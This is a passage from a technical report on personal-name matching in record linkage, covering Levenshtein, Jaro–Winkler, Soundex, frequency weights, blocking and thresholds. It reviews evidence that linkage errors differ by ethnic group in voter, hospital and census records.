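Turning Li into Lee takes two edits, and the longer name has three letters, so the similarity is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. One edit to Christopherson, which has 14 letters, gives a similarity of 0.93. A single typing error therefore lowers the similarity by 0.33 for a three-letter name but only 0.07 for a 14-letter name.

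Name length matters most for Chinese and Korean names. For *FairNM*, Liu and Frasincar collected about 260,000 names from Wikipedia and found that full names in most languages typically had 13 to 18 characters, while Chinese and Korean names were clearly shorter. They also cite a 2019 study by Karakasidis and Pitoura, which found that popular comparators performed worse on Asian names and attributed this to length. But "Asian" is a crude category for studying name length. In North Carolina's voter register, Lam and colleagues found that Asian voters' forenames averaged 5.89 letters, nearly the same as the 5.95 for non-Hispanic white voters. The lengths varied more among Asian voters, so the group's average can hide a problem with its shortest names.

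Levenshtein distance also gives every letter equal weight. *Cross-Language Personal Name Mapping* (2014) gives the example of Hamed and Mohamed, two different names that are two edits apart and so score 0.71. Mohammed and Muhamad, two spellings of one name, are three edits apart and score 0.63.

### Jaro–Winkler: rewarding a shared beginning

Jaro similarity, which dates from work on matching names in the US census, allows letters to be slightly out of place. Lankes, Kocher and colleagues (2026), in *Joining Large String Collections with Jaro-Winkler Similarity*, set out the steps. Two identical letters match if their positions differ by no more than half the length of the longer name, rounded down, minus one. Each letter can match only once. If m letters match, the software lists them in the order in which they appear in each name, counts the positions where the two lists differ, and halves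 that number to get t, the number of transpositions. For names of lengths a and b:

Jaro = ⅓ × (m/a + m/b + (m − t)/m)

If no letters match, the score is 0. Winkler's version adds a bonus for up to four identical opening letters, whose number is l:

Jaro–Winkler = Jaro + 0.1 × l × (1 − Jaro)

Christopherson and Christophersen have 13 matching letters out of 14, all in order, so their Jaro score is 0.95. The four-letter bonus raises it to 0.97. In Li and Lee, only the L matches, which gives ⅓ × (1/2 + 1/3 + 1), or 0.61, and the bonus raises it to 0.65. Lankes and colleagues, like many programs, add the bonus only if the Jaro score is at least 0.7, so this pair would stay at 0.61.

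The Jaro score also makes no allowance for misplaced letters in names of three letters or fewer, so a letter matches only if it is in the same position in both names. If somebody types Jun as Jnu, only the J matches and the score is 0.56. The same slip in a five-letter name, Brian typed as Brina, scores 0.93.

Winkler added the bonus for matching first letters because typists make more mistakes towards the end of a name. Lankes and colleagues calculate that two eight-letter names need seven letters in common to score 0.85 if their first letters differ, but only five if their first four letters agree. Winkler's premise seems reasonable for ordinary American records. In the North Carolina register, changes confined to the start of a forename made up at most 0.5% of forename changes in any ethnic group. But transliteration often changes the start of a name. Xalxo and Khalkho share an a, an l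 and an o in the same order, but they get no bonus because their first letters differ, so their score stays at 0.68.

The bonus can also help different names match. According to *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), Robert and Roberta score 0.97, the same as the two Christophersons, while Robert and Bob score 0.50. Names may share their first letters by chance more often in some groups than in others. Lam and colleagues counted how many other names in the register began with the same three letters as each voter's forename. The average was about 58,000 for non-Hispanic white voters and 25,000 for Asian voters, so a shared beginning is weaker evidence that two records match for white voters.

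### When one of two surnames is missing

Jaro–Winkler gives Garcia Marquez and Garcia a score of 0.89, but Garcia Marquez and Marquez only 0.48. Because the full surname has 14 characters, matching letters can be at most six places apart. Every letter of Marquez is seven places further along in the full surname, so none of them counts as a match there. The only matches are the a and r of Marquez with the a and r in Garcia.

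Yancey shows that this is a general problem. If two surnames have the same length, at least four letters each and no letters in common, Jaro–Winkler gives the first alone 0.9 against the full double surname and the second alone 0. Levenshtein would give both 0.5 if the space were left out. A clerk who keeps only the last surname therefore lowers the Jaro–Winkler score more than one who keeps only the first, although each drops half of the name.

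The difference would matter to Beatriz Lima Ferreira, whose benefits record has only Ferreira. Ferreira scores 0.71 against Lima Ferreira, below the 0.8 minimum for the partial credit described earlier, so her match probability stays at 63%. If the benefits office had kept Lima instead, the surnames would have scored 0.86 and the probability would have been about 93%.

Yancey tested the comparators on names from the 2000 US census and a follow-up survey, using records that clerks had already matched. The test used 75,574 distinct pairs of surnames that differed between the two sources, split into 24 files, three of which contained mostly Hispanic surnames. At the same cut-off, true pairs passed more often in these three files than in the others, but so did random pairs of different people's surnames.

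The Census Bureau's standard comparator added two further bonuses to Winkler's, one for letters that typists often confuse and one for long names. It found an average of 40% of the true pairs in the Hispanic files, using cut-offs that admitted up to 0.2% of random pairs. Removing the two extra bonuses raised this to 56%. In the other 21 files, removing them changed the results by at most about one percentage point, so anyone who judged the bonuses mainly on those files would have had little reason to drop them.

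Random pairs of surnames were far more likely to look like matches in the Hispanic files, where 0.6% scored above 0.89, than in the main surname files, where 0.04% did. Yancey gives two likely reasons. The Hispanic files had fewer distinct surnames, so random pairs were more often identical. They also had double surnames, which are long, so a difference of one or two letters lowers their score less. This helps people with double surnames when a clerk mistypes a letter, but it also makes them easier to confuse with each other.

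Yancey also built a hybrid that uses an edit-based score whenever the Jaro–Winkler score is unusually low by comparison. In the Hispanic files, the hybrid found 8 to 9 percentage points more of the true pairs than the standard comparator, but took about three times as long to run. The benefit was much smaller when Yancey linked whole records, because other fields could make up for a poor surname score. In the largest batch, the hybrid found only 15 more true matches out of about 560,000. But with a cut-off strict enough to allow just 38 false matches, it accepted 4,543 more true pairs, which would otherwise have gone to clerical review.

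### Soundex: coding the sound

Soundex descends from a method that Robert Russell patented in 1918. The National Archives' *Soundex System* explains the version that American archivists use to index census records by surname. This version keeps the first letter, ignores every later vowel, H, W and Y, and turns the remaining letters into digits: B, F, P and V become 1, D and T become 3, L becomes 4, M and N become 5, R becomes 6, and every other consonant becomes 2.

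Neighbouring letters that share a digit are coded once, even if an H or W separates them, but both are coded if a vowel separates them. The code stops after three digits, and names with too few consonants get zeros at the end. In Khalkho, the K stays, the l becomes 4 and the second k becomes 2, so the code is K420.

Soundex works well when only the vowels vary. It codes Mohammed, Muhamad and Mohamet all as M530, which solves much of the problem that Arabic's unwritten vowels cause. But it also gives M530 to Mahmoud, a different name, and gives M300 to Md, an abbreviation of Mohammed.

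*Matching Entities Across Online Social Networks* (2014) points out that keeping the first letter is a serious weakness of Soundex. The codes for Xalxo and Khalkho have the same digits and differ only in the initial. The same happens with Yeltsin (Y432) and the passport spelling Eltsin (E432), and with Huang (H520) and Wong (W520), the Mandarin and Cantonese forms of 黃. Jaro–Winkler handles Yeltsin and Eltsin much better, scoring them 0.95 even without the bonus for a shared beginning. Prefixes cause a similar problem for Soundex. The National Archives advises looking up names such as VanDeusen both with and without the prefix. An Arabic name would need the same treatment, since Alrazi is A462 and Razi is R200.

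Soundex has almost nothing to code after the first letter of short names made mostly of vowels. Li, Lee, Liu, Lu, Lai and Lau are all L000. Three different surnames in Hong Kong spelling, 周 (Chow), 趙 (Chiu) and 蔡 (Choi), all become C000. The Pinyin spelling of 周, Zhou, becomes Z000, so two spellings of the same surname don't match.

A longer Soundex code can separate some long names, but Li and Liu remain identical however many digits it allows. The computer system of Nebraska's health and human services department allows up to seven digits, according to the department's *Overview of the N-FOCUS Soundex*. That is enough to tell Christopherson from Christie, which are both C623 in the standard version. According to the same guide, the system codes surnames by their sound "when pronounced in English".

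### Codes for other languages

Later codes use more detailed rules, and most of them also suit particular languages.

| Code | Designed for | Main change from Soundex |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphone | English | Rules for groups of letters and irregular spellings |
| Double Metaphone | English, including surnames of foreign origin | Extra rules for Slavic, Germanic, Romance and some other names |
| Cologne phonetics | German | Digits that can depend on the neighbouring letter |
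| Arabic Soundex | Names in Arabic script | Groups of similar Arabic consonants |
| Beider–Morse | Several languages, mostly European | A guess at the name's language, then that language's rules |

More detailed English rules don't necessarily help match names that aren't English. Metaphone treats an X at the start of a word as an S, as in "xylophone", so it doesn't bring Xalxo any closer to Khalkho. Arabic Soundex works on the original script but gives Sālim and Salīm the same code, because it ignores long vowels.

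The Beider–Morse method came out of genealogical research. Beider and Morse complain that most Soundex-based systems return too many matches, most of them obviously useless. IIJG's *Beider-Morse Phonetic Name Matching* describes how their method tries to identify a name's language from its spelling, then uses that language's rules to write the name in a phonetic alphabet. This should help with a name such as Schwarz, whose spelling is clearly German. A spelling such as Lee gives much less evidence of its language, and the method has no rules for Chinese or Korean.

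Özbey, Kaplan and Kahya (2026), in *Evaluation of Phonetic Encoding Algorithms on Transcription Datasets*, measured how closely sound codes follow pronunciation. They tested 23 codes on English words, five on German, and two each on French and Swedish, choosing these languages because codes for others are harder to find. Russell's original index scored highest at giving similar codes to English words that sound alike (93.9 out of 100) and lowest at giving different codes to words that sound different (79.7). The test used dictionary words, so it doesn't measure errors on names, but the results support Beider and Morse's complaint about coarse codes.

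### Comparing names part by part

Whole-string comparison gives reordered names very low scores. Yao Ming and Ming Yao contain the same letters, but turning one into the other takes eight Levenshtein edits, which gives a score of 0. Their Jaro–Winkler score is 0.42, and only because the spaces match. If a form has separate boxes for given and family names, the software compares Yao with Ming twice and records two disagreements.

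Token comparison ignores the order of the parts in a name. In Liu and Frasincar's version, the software compares every part of one name with every part of the other, chooses the best one-to-one pairing and averages the scores. When it compares Ahmed Mohammed Ahmad with Ahmad Achmed, the two Ahmads score 1 and Ahmed and Achmed score 0.83. Mohammed has no partner and is left out, so the average is 0.92. The Levenshtein similarity between the full names is 0.45. The software also tries joining neighbouring parts, which lets it match Ze Dong with Zedong.

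Because unmatched parts do not lower the score, Garcia matches both Garcia Marquez and Garcia Lopez perfectly. A person with a single recorded name will match every longer name that contains it, which is a particular risk for people from southern India or Indonesia. An older method by Monge and Elkan is looser still. *Cross-Language Personal Name Mapping* describes it as matching two parts if they are equal or if one is the beginning of the other. This allows an initial to match a full name, but it also makes Li match Liu, Lin and Liang.

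A shared surname can also outweigh a difference in given names when the scores are averaged. The given names of Ho-young Lee and Hyun-Jun Lee score 0.36, but the identical surname raises the average to 0.68. Liu and Frasincar reduce the average to 0.53 by giving common names less weight.

The researchers tested their system on 36,000 names, 3,000 from each of 12 language groups, which they altered by swapping or dropping parts and adding typing errors. Comparing tokens instead of whole strings made matching more accurate overall but less even across the language groups. Adding the weights for common names and a small neural network for short ones reversed the loss of evenness when the software had to find more than 98% of true matches. Without that requirement, the full system remained slightly less even than plain Levenshtein. The researchers created the errors themselves, so the results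 may differ for errors that clerks and forms introduce.

### Jaro–Winkler thresholds and real name changes

Lam, Ziyad and colleagues (2024), in *How ethnic name variations influence data linkage results*, studied actual changes to names across 11 annual copies of North Carolina's voter register, from 2011 to 2021. They found 124,009 cases in which a voter's first name differed from one year to the next and 485,807 in which the last name did. They then examined whether Jaro–Winkler thresholds of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 would match the old and new names at different rates for different ethnic groups. Their published abstract gives only preliminary results, without match rates for each group, so it doesn't show which groups a given threshold favours.

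A later paper by Lam and colleagues also tests comparators on simulated errors, but breaks the changes down by type. The table combines changes of one and two letters, the kind that a spelling comparator is most likely to still score as a match.

| Ethnic group | Share of forename changes | Share of surname changes |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Hispanic Black | 42.8% | 1.0% |
| Hispanic | 21.4% | 2.0% |
| Non-Hispanic white | 15.0% | 0.6% |
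| Asian | 12.4% | 3.2% |

Most surname changes were too large for any spelling comparator to link the old and new names. In every group, more than half of the changes involved at least seven edits, probably because of marriage. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 would recover few of these people, mostly those whose old and new surnames happened to be similar.

The forename figures differ far more between groups. More of the changes among Black voters were small, so a spelling comparator would probably recognise a larger share of them than of the changes among white or Asian voters. A gap in match rates at a fixed threshold would therefore reflect both the kinds of changes in each group's names and how the formula scores them. The percentages also do not measure how often each group's names changed.

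Whether two names match depends on the comparator as well as the threshold. Dharmawimala, Christen and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ethnic name characteristics on string similarities*, compared several comparators on different versions of the same people's names in a large population database. The comparators often gave the same pair very different scores, and some spread their scores over a wider range than others. A threshold chosen for one comparator therefore can't simply be reused for another. At a threshold of 0.8, "Garcia Marquez" and "Garcia" would match under Jaro–Winkler and token comparison but not under Levenshtein.

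## How name frequency, blocking and thresholds treat groups differently

Two records with the surname Kim are less likely to belong to the same person than two records with the surname Khalkho. The basic Fellegi–Sunter model does not account for this difference because it uses a single u-probability for everyone in the file. That figure is too low for groups in which many people share a few surnames, so the software gives too much weight to surname matches between their records.

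Suppose surnames agree in 95% of true pairs (m = 0.95) and in 0.2% of pairs of different people (u = 0.002). Agreement then adds log₂(0.95/0.002), or 8.9 points, to a pair's match score. In a group where 3% of pairs of different people share a surname, agreement should add only log₂(0.95/0.03), or 5.0 points. The extra 3.9 points overstate the odds of a match 15-fold.

An error of that size can change the decision. With the other weights from Beatriz's example, if two records have the same surname, date of birth and sex but different forenames, the software would put the probability of a match at 90%, when the correct figure for this group is 37%.

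### How concentrated surnames are

In the 2020 census, the ten most common surnames among Hispanic Americans covered 14.2% of the group, while the top ten among people who gave their race as white alone covered 4.4%, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States* (2026). The bureau's *Hispanic Surnames Rise in Popularity* (2017) reports that in 2010, 26 surnames covered a quarter of the Hispanic population, and that Black and Asian Americans also had less varied surnames than white Americans.

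Surnames are far more concentrated in South Korea, where the census shares are 21.5% for Kim, 14.7% for Lee and 8.4% for Park (Choi, 2016, *Kim, Lee, Park remain three most common surnames*).

Squaring such shares and adding the results gives a u-probability. The chance that two random South Koreans are both called Kim is 0.215², or 4.6%. Lee and Park bring the total to 7.5%, and every other surname raises it a little more. At u = 0.075, agreement on a surname is worth at most 3.7 points.

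The American figures give only a lower limit on each group's u-probability, because they don't include each surname's share. Ten surnames that together cover 14.2% of a group contribute at least 0.002 to its u-probability, and ten that cover 4.4% contribute at least 0.0002. The true values are higher, since the ten surnames are not equally common and each group has many others.

These chances apply within a group, so they matter most when the software compares members of the group with each other, as it does in a local clinic's files or after blocking on the postcode of a neighbourhood where many of them live.

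### Term-frequency adjustment

Term-frequency adjustment replaces the average u-probability with the frequency of the particular name. Splink does this for exact matches. If a share f of the population has the surname, agreement on it adds:

log₂(m/f) = log₂(m/u) + log₂(u/f)

The first term on the right is the ordinary weight, and the second is the adjustment. With m = 0.95 and u = 0.002, three surnames would score as follows.

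| Share of people with the surname | Ordinary weight | Adjustment | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.9 | −3.9 | 5.0 |
| 0.2% | 8.9 | 0 | 8.9 |
| 0.001% | 8.9 | +7.6 | 16.5 |

Splink keeps the adjustment separate so users can see its effect. In one of its examples, two records agree on an uncommon forename, surname and date of birth. Each adjustment adds about 5 points, which means each value is roughly 32 times rarer than the average u-probability implies.

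Frequencies also help to settle doubtful pairs without a clerk. *Frequency-Based Matching in Fellegi-Sunter Model of Record Linkage* (Winkler, 2000) extends the method so that the frequency tables rest on weaker assumptions. The extension can take more computing time but reduces manual work.

The adjustment makes the weights more accurate, but agreement on a common name is still weak evidence of a match. Suppose two files cover the same 100,000 people in a Korean district, and 21.5% of them are called Kim. Agreement on Kim adds only 2.1 points. Two records for a Kim that agree on surname, forename, date of birth and sex then score 6.2. That score means a 98.7% probability of a match, but it is below the benefits office's threshold of 7. With a rarer surname, the same pair would have passed. For people with very common names, the adjustment therefore prevents false matches but causes some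 true matches to be missed. In a simulation described in a later section, Lam, Cortina-Borja and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Ethnoracial-Based Linkage Bias with Feature and Frequency-Aware Methods*, found that the adjustment reduced ethnic gaps without removing them.

### When the frequencies mislead

A surname's frequency is accurate only for the population it came from. Suppose that 1% of a country's people are of Korean descent and have South Korea's mix of surnames. Kim then accounts for 0.215% of surnames nationally, and a national table would give agreement on Kim 8.8 points. Agreement is worth only 2.1 points in the Korean district, so the national table overstates the odds of a match there 100-fold. A table from South Korea would give agreement on Kim too few points in a national file, where the name is fairly rare, and could cause missed matches.

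Even a correct national table can mislead within a national file. If two records share a Korean forename, both people are probably Korean, and the chance that both have the surname Kim is much higher than 0.215%. The model therefore counts part of the same evidence twice, as it does with female forenames and sex.

Many names are missing from official tables. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) lists 156,621 surnames, each of which occurred at least 100 times. In the 2010 census, respondents reported about 6.3 million surnames, 62% of them only once. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) compared the new tables with voter files from Florida and North Carolina and found that the 100-occurrence cut-off disproportionately leaves out names common in immigrant communities.

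Linkage software has to give some weight to names missing from its frequency tables, and the program crate_anon does this by assigning them a default frequency. A low default suits a name that really is rare. It is too low for a surname that few Americans have but that is common in one town because many people from the same village settled there.

Variant spellings cause a different problem, because they divide a common name into several that look rare. Suppose 3% of people have the same name, and each clerk who records it picks one of ten spellings at random, all equally likely. Each spelling then has a frequency of 0.3%. With m = 0.95, the software adds 8.3 points when two records agree on a spelling. But two records of the same person agree only about one time in ten, so the true m is about 0.095 and the right weight is 5.0 points, the same as if everyone spelled the name the same way.

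The same people also lose points when the spellings differ. Software that requires exact agreement subtracts 4.3 points for each disagreement, although nine in ten of their true pairs disagree, so the right penalty is close to zero. One name can therefore cause both false and missed matches. The problem disappears if each person always uses the same spelling, because a shared rare spelling is then real evidence of a match.

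Some programs leave m out of this weight. *Frequency Dependent Weight Calculation*, from a linkage program's manual, gives the agreement weight as log₂(1/f). Leaving out m overstates the weight by only 0.07 points for a name that clerks record consistently (m = 0.95), but by 3.4 points for the name with ten spellings.

When two records nearly match, such as Mondal and Mandal, the software could use either spelling's frequency, but neither measures how common the name is across all its spellings. crate_anon also stores the frequencies of Metaphone sound codes, which can group such spellings together if the code suits the language.

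### True pairs that blocking removes

Better weights can't recover true pairs that blocking has already discarded. If blocking keeps 85% of a group's true pairs, even perfect scoring will miss the other 15%.

Blocking on surname works badly when the start of the surname varies across a person's records. Of the four records of Mohammad Rafiqul Islam Mondal, two have a last name beginning with M and two have one beginning with I. Blocking on the first letter keeps only two of the six pairs. Blocking on the whole last name keeps one, and blocking on year of birth keeps all six if the year is correct in every record.

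Most systems reduce the loss by using several blocking rules and comparing any pair that satisfies at least one. Suppose a surname rule loses 20% of one group's true pairs and 2% of another's, while a birth-year rule loses 5% of each group's. If the losses are independent, the two rules together lose 1% and 0.1%, so the gap shrinks from 18 percentage points to 0.9. The gap shrinks less if the people whose names vary also have unreliable birth dates.

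Common surnames produce very large blocks. In a file of 100,000 people, a surname shared by 3,000 of them produces a block of about 4.5 million pairs, while one shared by ten people produces 45. The larger block takes longer to process and creates many more chances for a false match. Some methods discard oversized blocks, which removes true pairs for people with the most common names.

Moslemi, Balamurugan and Milani (2024), in *Evaluating Blocking Biases in Entity Matching*, measured how evenly blocking treats groups. They tested eight methods on seven standard datasets. Some of the methods group records by whole values, others group them by runs of letters, and three use neural networks. The main measure was pair completeness, the share of true pairs that remain after blocking. A pair counted as a minority pair if at least one of its records belonged to the minority group.

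Most of the records describe products, research papers, beers, restaurants and songs rather than people, so the "minority" might be Microsoft products or dance music. The table gives some of the results.

| Records | Minority group | Blocking method | Majority pairs kept | Minority pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Made by Microsoft | Extended suffix | 84.8% | 66.7% |
| Products | Made by Microsoft | Q-gram | 95.7% | 96.7% |
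| Songs | Dance music | Standard | 100% | 92.5% |
| Beers | "Red" in the name | Extended q-gram | 87.2% | 96.6% |
| Papers | A female author's name | Standard | 99.8% | 100% |

The widest gap, 18 percentage points, came from extended suffix blocking, which groups records by shared stretches of text. On the same products, q-gram blocking, which uses short runs of letters, had a gap of only one point. The choice of method matters, but neither group was consistently worse off. Of the 56 combinations of method and collection, 26 kept a larger share of the majority's pairs, 24 kept a larger share of the minority's, and six showed no difference. Some gaps are based on very few pairs, such as the dance-music result, which amounts to three missing pairs out of 40.

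Moslemi and colleagues then passed the product pairs to a hypothetical matcher that never made a mistake. The gap for extended suffix blocking was still 18 points. A perfect matcher finds every true pair it receives and no others, so this result was inevitable, but it shows why testing a matcher alone can hide a disparity. Moslemi's later thesis, *Fairness in Entity Matching and Blocking*, describes the final disparities as amplified, but the perfect-matcher test shows only that the matcher left the gap unchanged.

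The researchers also hid the group-defining field from the blocking software. In most cases the gap grew, perhaps because the field had helped put the minority's true pairs in the same block.

Matches that blocking loses are hard to recover. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026) tried to link companies in the same corporate family, using 114,230 records. Where two related companies' names had no word in common, all the blocking strategies combined missed 93.2% of the links, even though some strategies used meaning or information other than names. The best single strategy kept 72.5% of all links but only 2.9% of those between companies whose names shared no word. Related companies can have wholly unrelated names, so the figures are weak evidence of how often blocking separates Xalxo from Khalkho. They suggest that adding more blocking rules may not be enough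 when names have nothing in common.

Files that are small enough can be linked without blocking. *FlexRL* (2026) tested several linkage programs on an Italian household survey, with and without blocking by region. Without blocking, the FlexRL program found a larger share of the true links, but a larger share of the links it accepted were false. The comparable programs gave similar results either way.

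### One threshold for two groups

After scoring the remaining pairs, the software usually applies the same threshold to everybody. This does not produce equal error rates, because the groups' scores differ. In an invented example, Group A has varied surnames that clerks spell consistently, and Group B shares a few surnames that clerks spell in several ways. Each group has 1,000 true pairs and 100,000 pairs of different people.

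| Threshold | Missed matches, A | Missed matches, B | False matches, A | False matches, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 220 | 2 | 10 |
| 7 | 30 | 120 | 10 | 60 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 300 |

Group B has more missed matches and more false matches at every threshold, because variant spellings lower the scores of its true pairs and shared surnames raise the scores of its false pairs. Lowering the threshold from 10 to 4 reduces the gap in missed matches from 160 to 30 but widens the gap in false matches from 8 to 250. The lower threshold would probably help Group B at a benefits office and harm it on a watchlist.

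Setting a separate threshold for each group wouldn't remove the trade-off between missed and false matches. With a threshold of 7 for Group A and 4 for Group B, the groups would have similar numbers of missed matches (30 and 40), but Group B would have 300 false matches to Group A's 10.

The gap between groups changes with the threshold, so a matcher that looks fair at one setting may be unfair at another. In *Reducing Biases in Record Matching Through Scores Calibration*, Moslemi and Milani (2024) tested five neural-network matchers on the same kinds of product and publication records. For one combination of matcher and records, the share of true matches found differed between the groups by 14 percentage points at a threshold of 0.1, 1.35 points at 0.5 and 3.38 points at 0.95. For another combination, the gap was 1.8 points at 0.1 and 33.8 points at 0.5. An auditor who tested only at 0.5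 would have passed the first combination and failed the second. Testing only at 0.1 would have reversed both results.

Moslemi and Milani propose averaging the size of the gap over every threshold from 0 to 1. This catches disparities that a test at a single threshold would miss, but it gives equal weight to thresholds that nobody would use. An organisation that has already chosen a threshold still needs the error rates at that threshold.

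### Weights that vary with the patient

Raising a match threshold reduces false matches but misses more true ones, and lowering it does the reverse. Better weights can reduce missed matches without adding false ones, because they change which pairs score highest. Harron, Hagger-Johnson and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Utilising identifier error variation in linkage of large administrative data sources* by letting the weights depend on each patient's age, sex and ethnic group.

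The study used 30,000 English hospital records, 10,000 each from infants under one, children aged five or six and young adults aged 18 or 19. It linked them by NHS number to a central NHS register, which served as the reference standard, and compared sex, date of birth and postcode in the two sources. It used no names, so it tests the general idea of varying the weights but not the effect on name matching.

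Sex and date of birth were wrong or missing in 0.11% of records, but postcode was wrong or missing in 53%, largely because it was missing from 83% of the infants' records. The odds of an error were 11% lower for Asian patients than for white patients.

The researchers calculated separate m- and u-probabilities for 36 combinations of age, sex and ethnic group. Under the new weights, a pair of records that agreed on date of birth and sex but not on postcode scored 9.2 for infants and 7.9 for children aged five or six. A postcode disagreement lowered the score less for infants because their postcodes were often missing, and the method counted a missing value as a disagreement.

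To test the weights, the researchers simulated 500 datasets in which the task was to find repeat admissions of the same patient. They resampled the patterns of agreement from the real records and added errors to the NHS numbers in four ways:

- 30% of numbers missing or wrong at random
- 0.5% missing or wrong at random
- 30% missing or wrong overall, with the risk doubled in records that had another error
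- 30% missing or wrong overall, with the risk varying by ethnic group

The software found 79% of the true matches with ordinary weights and 97% with patient-specific weights. For each method, the threshold limited the software to accepting no more than 1% of pairs of different people as matches.

Missed matches made the estimated readmission rate too low. The true rate was 8.8%, but ordinary weights gave 7.4% in three of the scenarios and 6.9% when errors clustered in the same records. Patient-specific weights gave 8.7% or 8.8% in every scenario. With ordinary weights, the estimates were least accurate for Mixed, Asian and Black patients, even though Asian patients' records had the fewest errors.

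The jump from 79% to 97% is probably larger than a hospital would see in practice. The researchers derived the weights from the same records they resampled for the simulation, and they could hold false matches to 1% only because they knew which records belonged to the same person. The result also combines the effects of age, sex and ethnic group, and age may account for much of the gain because so many infants had no postcode.

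Harron and colleagues also tried separate weights for each of 388 hospitals, ignoring the patients' characteristics. With these weights, the estimated readmission rate was within 0.2% of the true figure in every scenario, slightly closer than with the patient-specific weights. A linkage team might therefore get much of the benefit without recording anyone's ethnic group, if it had enough known matches from each hospital to estimate the weights.

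## Error rates measured in health, death and criminal justice records

To measure error rates by group, researchers need records with known true matches and reliable data on each person's group, but they rarely have both. Several of the main studies tested software that doesn't compare names, so the ethnic gaps they found come from missing identity numbers, changed addresses and poor record-keeping. The clearest evidence about names comes from Texas, where researchers used fingerprints to check the decisions of human reviewers.

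### How researchers find the errors

The most direct test is to run the software on a reference standard, a set of records whose true matches researchers know from better evidence, and count its mistakes. The mother-and-baby study did this with NHS numbers. The test gives both error rates, but records with better evidence are often unusual. Lauren, Gareta and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing integration of administrative databases in South Africa's HIV program*, had national ID numbers for only 10% of their records, and had to adjust their error estimates because those records weren't representative of the rest. Clinics that record ID numbers probably record names more carefully too, in which case an unadjusted test would make the software look too accurate.

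Without a reference standard, researchers can compare the records that the software linked with those it did not link. Harron and colleagues point out that this works only if every record should have a partner, as every birth should have a delivery record. It doesn't work for links to a register of deaths, because most people without a link are still alive. The comparison also can't detect false matches, since a baby linked to the wrong mother still counts as linked.

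Biometric records avoid both problems, and a fingerprint doesn't depend on how anyone spells a name. The best automated fingerprint systems have false match and missed match rates of about 0.1%. But the people whose fingerprints are on file, such as prisoners, aren't typical of the population.

All three methods also depend on knowing each person's ethnic group. *How is ethnicity reported, described, and analysed in health research* notes that health workers sometimes infer it from a patient's appearance or nationality, and sometimes don't record it. *Understanding the quality of ethnicity data* describes a project that compared English health records with people's own answers in the 2021 census. According to the research charity Wellcome, the two disagreed in more than a third of cases for people in the Mixed groups.

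Wrong ethnicity labels usually make gaps in error rates look smaller. Suppose the true missed-match rate is 3% for Mixed patients and 1% for everyone else. If a third of the people recorded as Mixed belong to other groups, the measured rate for Mixed patients will be about 2.3%.

A study that infers ethnicity from names may count a Chinese American called Lee as white, or do the same with a Mexican American who took the surname Smith when she married. Its "Chinese" and "Hispanic" groups then contain mainly people with distinctive names, so it measures the software's error rates for those people rather than for all Chinese or Hispanic people.

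Small groups are the most common weakness in these studies. A study needs about 2,300 known true matches from each group to have an 80% chance of telling a missed match rate of 1% from one of 2%, at the usual 5% significance level. Software that misses none of 30 true matches could still have an actual missed match rate of nearly 10%.

### English hospital records

England's hospital database links a patient's admissions by the three exact rules described earlier, which use no names. Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues (2015), in *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm*, tested those rules on 166,406 admissions to children's intensive care units. The units' audit network had already given each child an ID using a scoring method that compared names, and staff had reviewed the doubtful cases.

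According to that ID, 88,596 admissions were readmissions of a child already in the data. The rules missed 3,609 of these, or 4.1%. They also wrongly linked 176 of the other 77,810 admissions, or 0.2%. The table counts patients instead of admissions, and it gives missed matches as a share of the patients whose records the rules left unlinked, not of true matches.

| Ethnic group | Linked patients with a false match | Unlinked patients with a missed match |
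|---|---|---|
| White | 34 of 15,184 (0.2%) | 562 of 53,152 (1.1%) |
| Mixed | 2 of 578 (0.3%) | 25 of 1,829 (1.4%) |
| Asian | 10 of 2,350 (0.4%) | 89 of 6,483 (1.4%) |
| Black | 11 of 1,032 (1.1%) | 69 of 3,288 (2.1%) |
| Other | 8 of 587 (1.4%) | 114 of 2,019 (5.6%) |
| Not recorded | 50 of 6,055 (0.8%) | 695 of 19,770 (3.5%) |

Hagger-Johnson and colleagues also adjusted for age, sex, deprivation and hospital. They report that the odds of a missed match were 3.59 times as high for Black children as for white children, 2.38 times as high for the Other group and 1.35 times as high for Asian children. These figures are hard to reconcile with the counts. The Other group has the narrowest confidence interval of any ethnic group even though it is one of the smallest, and the widest interval is for children with no recorded ethnicity, who had the most missed matches.

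The labels are probably off by one row. If so, the odds ratios are 3.59 for the Other group, 1.35 for Black children and 1.17 for Asian children, though the ratio for Asian children could be due to chance. With the same correction, the odds of a false match would be about three times as high for Black children as for white children, with no clear difference between Asian and white children.

Names can't have caused these errors directly. In 131 of the 176 false matches, the NHS number was missing or different, so the rules relied on details such as sex, date of birth and postcode, which same-sex twins share. In about a third of the missed matches, sex and date of birth agreed but the NHS number and postcode were both missing or different. Names could still have affected the reference standard. If the audit network gave two IDs to a child whose name varied, the study would not have counted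 a missed match between that child's records.

Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues (2017) then tested the rules on the hospital database itself in *Probabilistic linking to enhance deterministic algorithms and reduce linkage errors*. They used 417,259 admissions between 1998 and 2015 for patients born on the 13th or 28th of any month in four chosen years. They also tried adding a scoring step for records the rules had left unlinked. The table gives missed matches as a share of true matches.

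| Ethnic group | NHS number missing, 1998–2003 | Missed by rules, 1998–2003 | Missed with scoring, 1998–2003 | Missed by rules, 2010–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 37.8% | 6.8% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Asian | 42.1% | 7.0% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Black | 55.0% | 7.0% | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| Chinese/Other | 62.4% | 11.7% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Not recorded | 52.9% | 10.4% | 2.7% | 0.9% |

Scoring cut the gap in missed matches between the Chinese/Other and white groups from 4.9 percentage points to 0.7, without using names. With the rules alone, better recording had reduced the gap to 0.6 points by 2010–2015, although the Chinese/Other rate was still three times the white rate. Missing NHS numbers explain much of the pattern but not all of it. Black patients' records lacked the number far more often than white patients' records, yet the rules missed almost the same share of matches for both groups.

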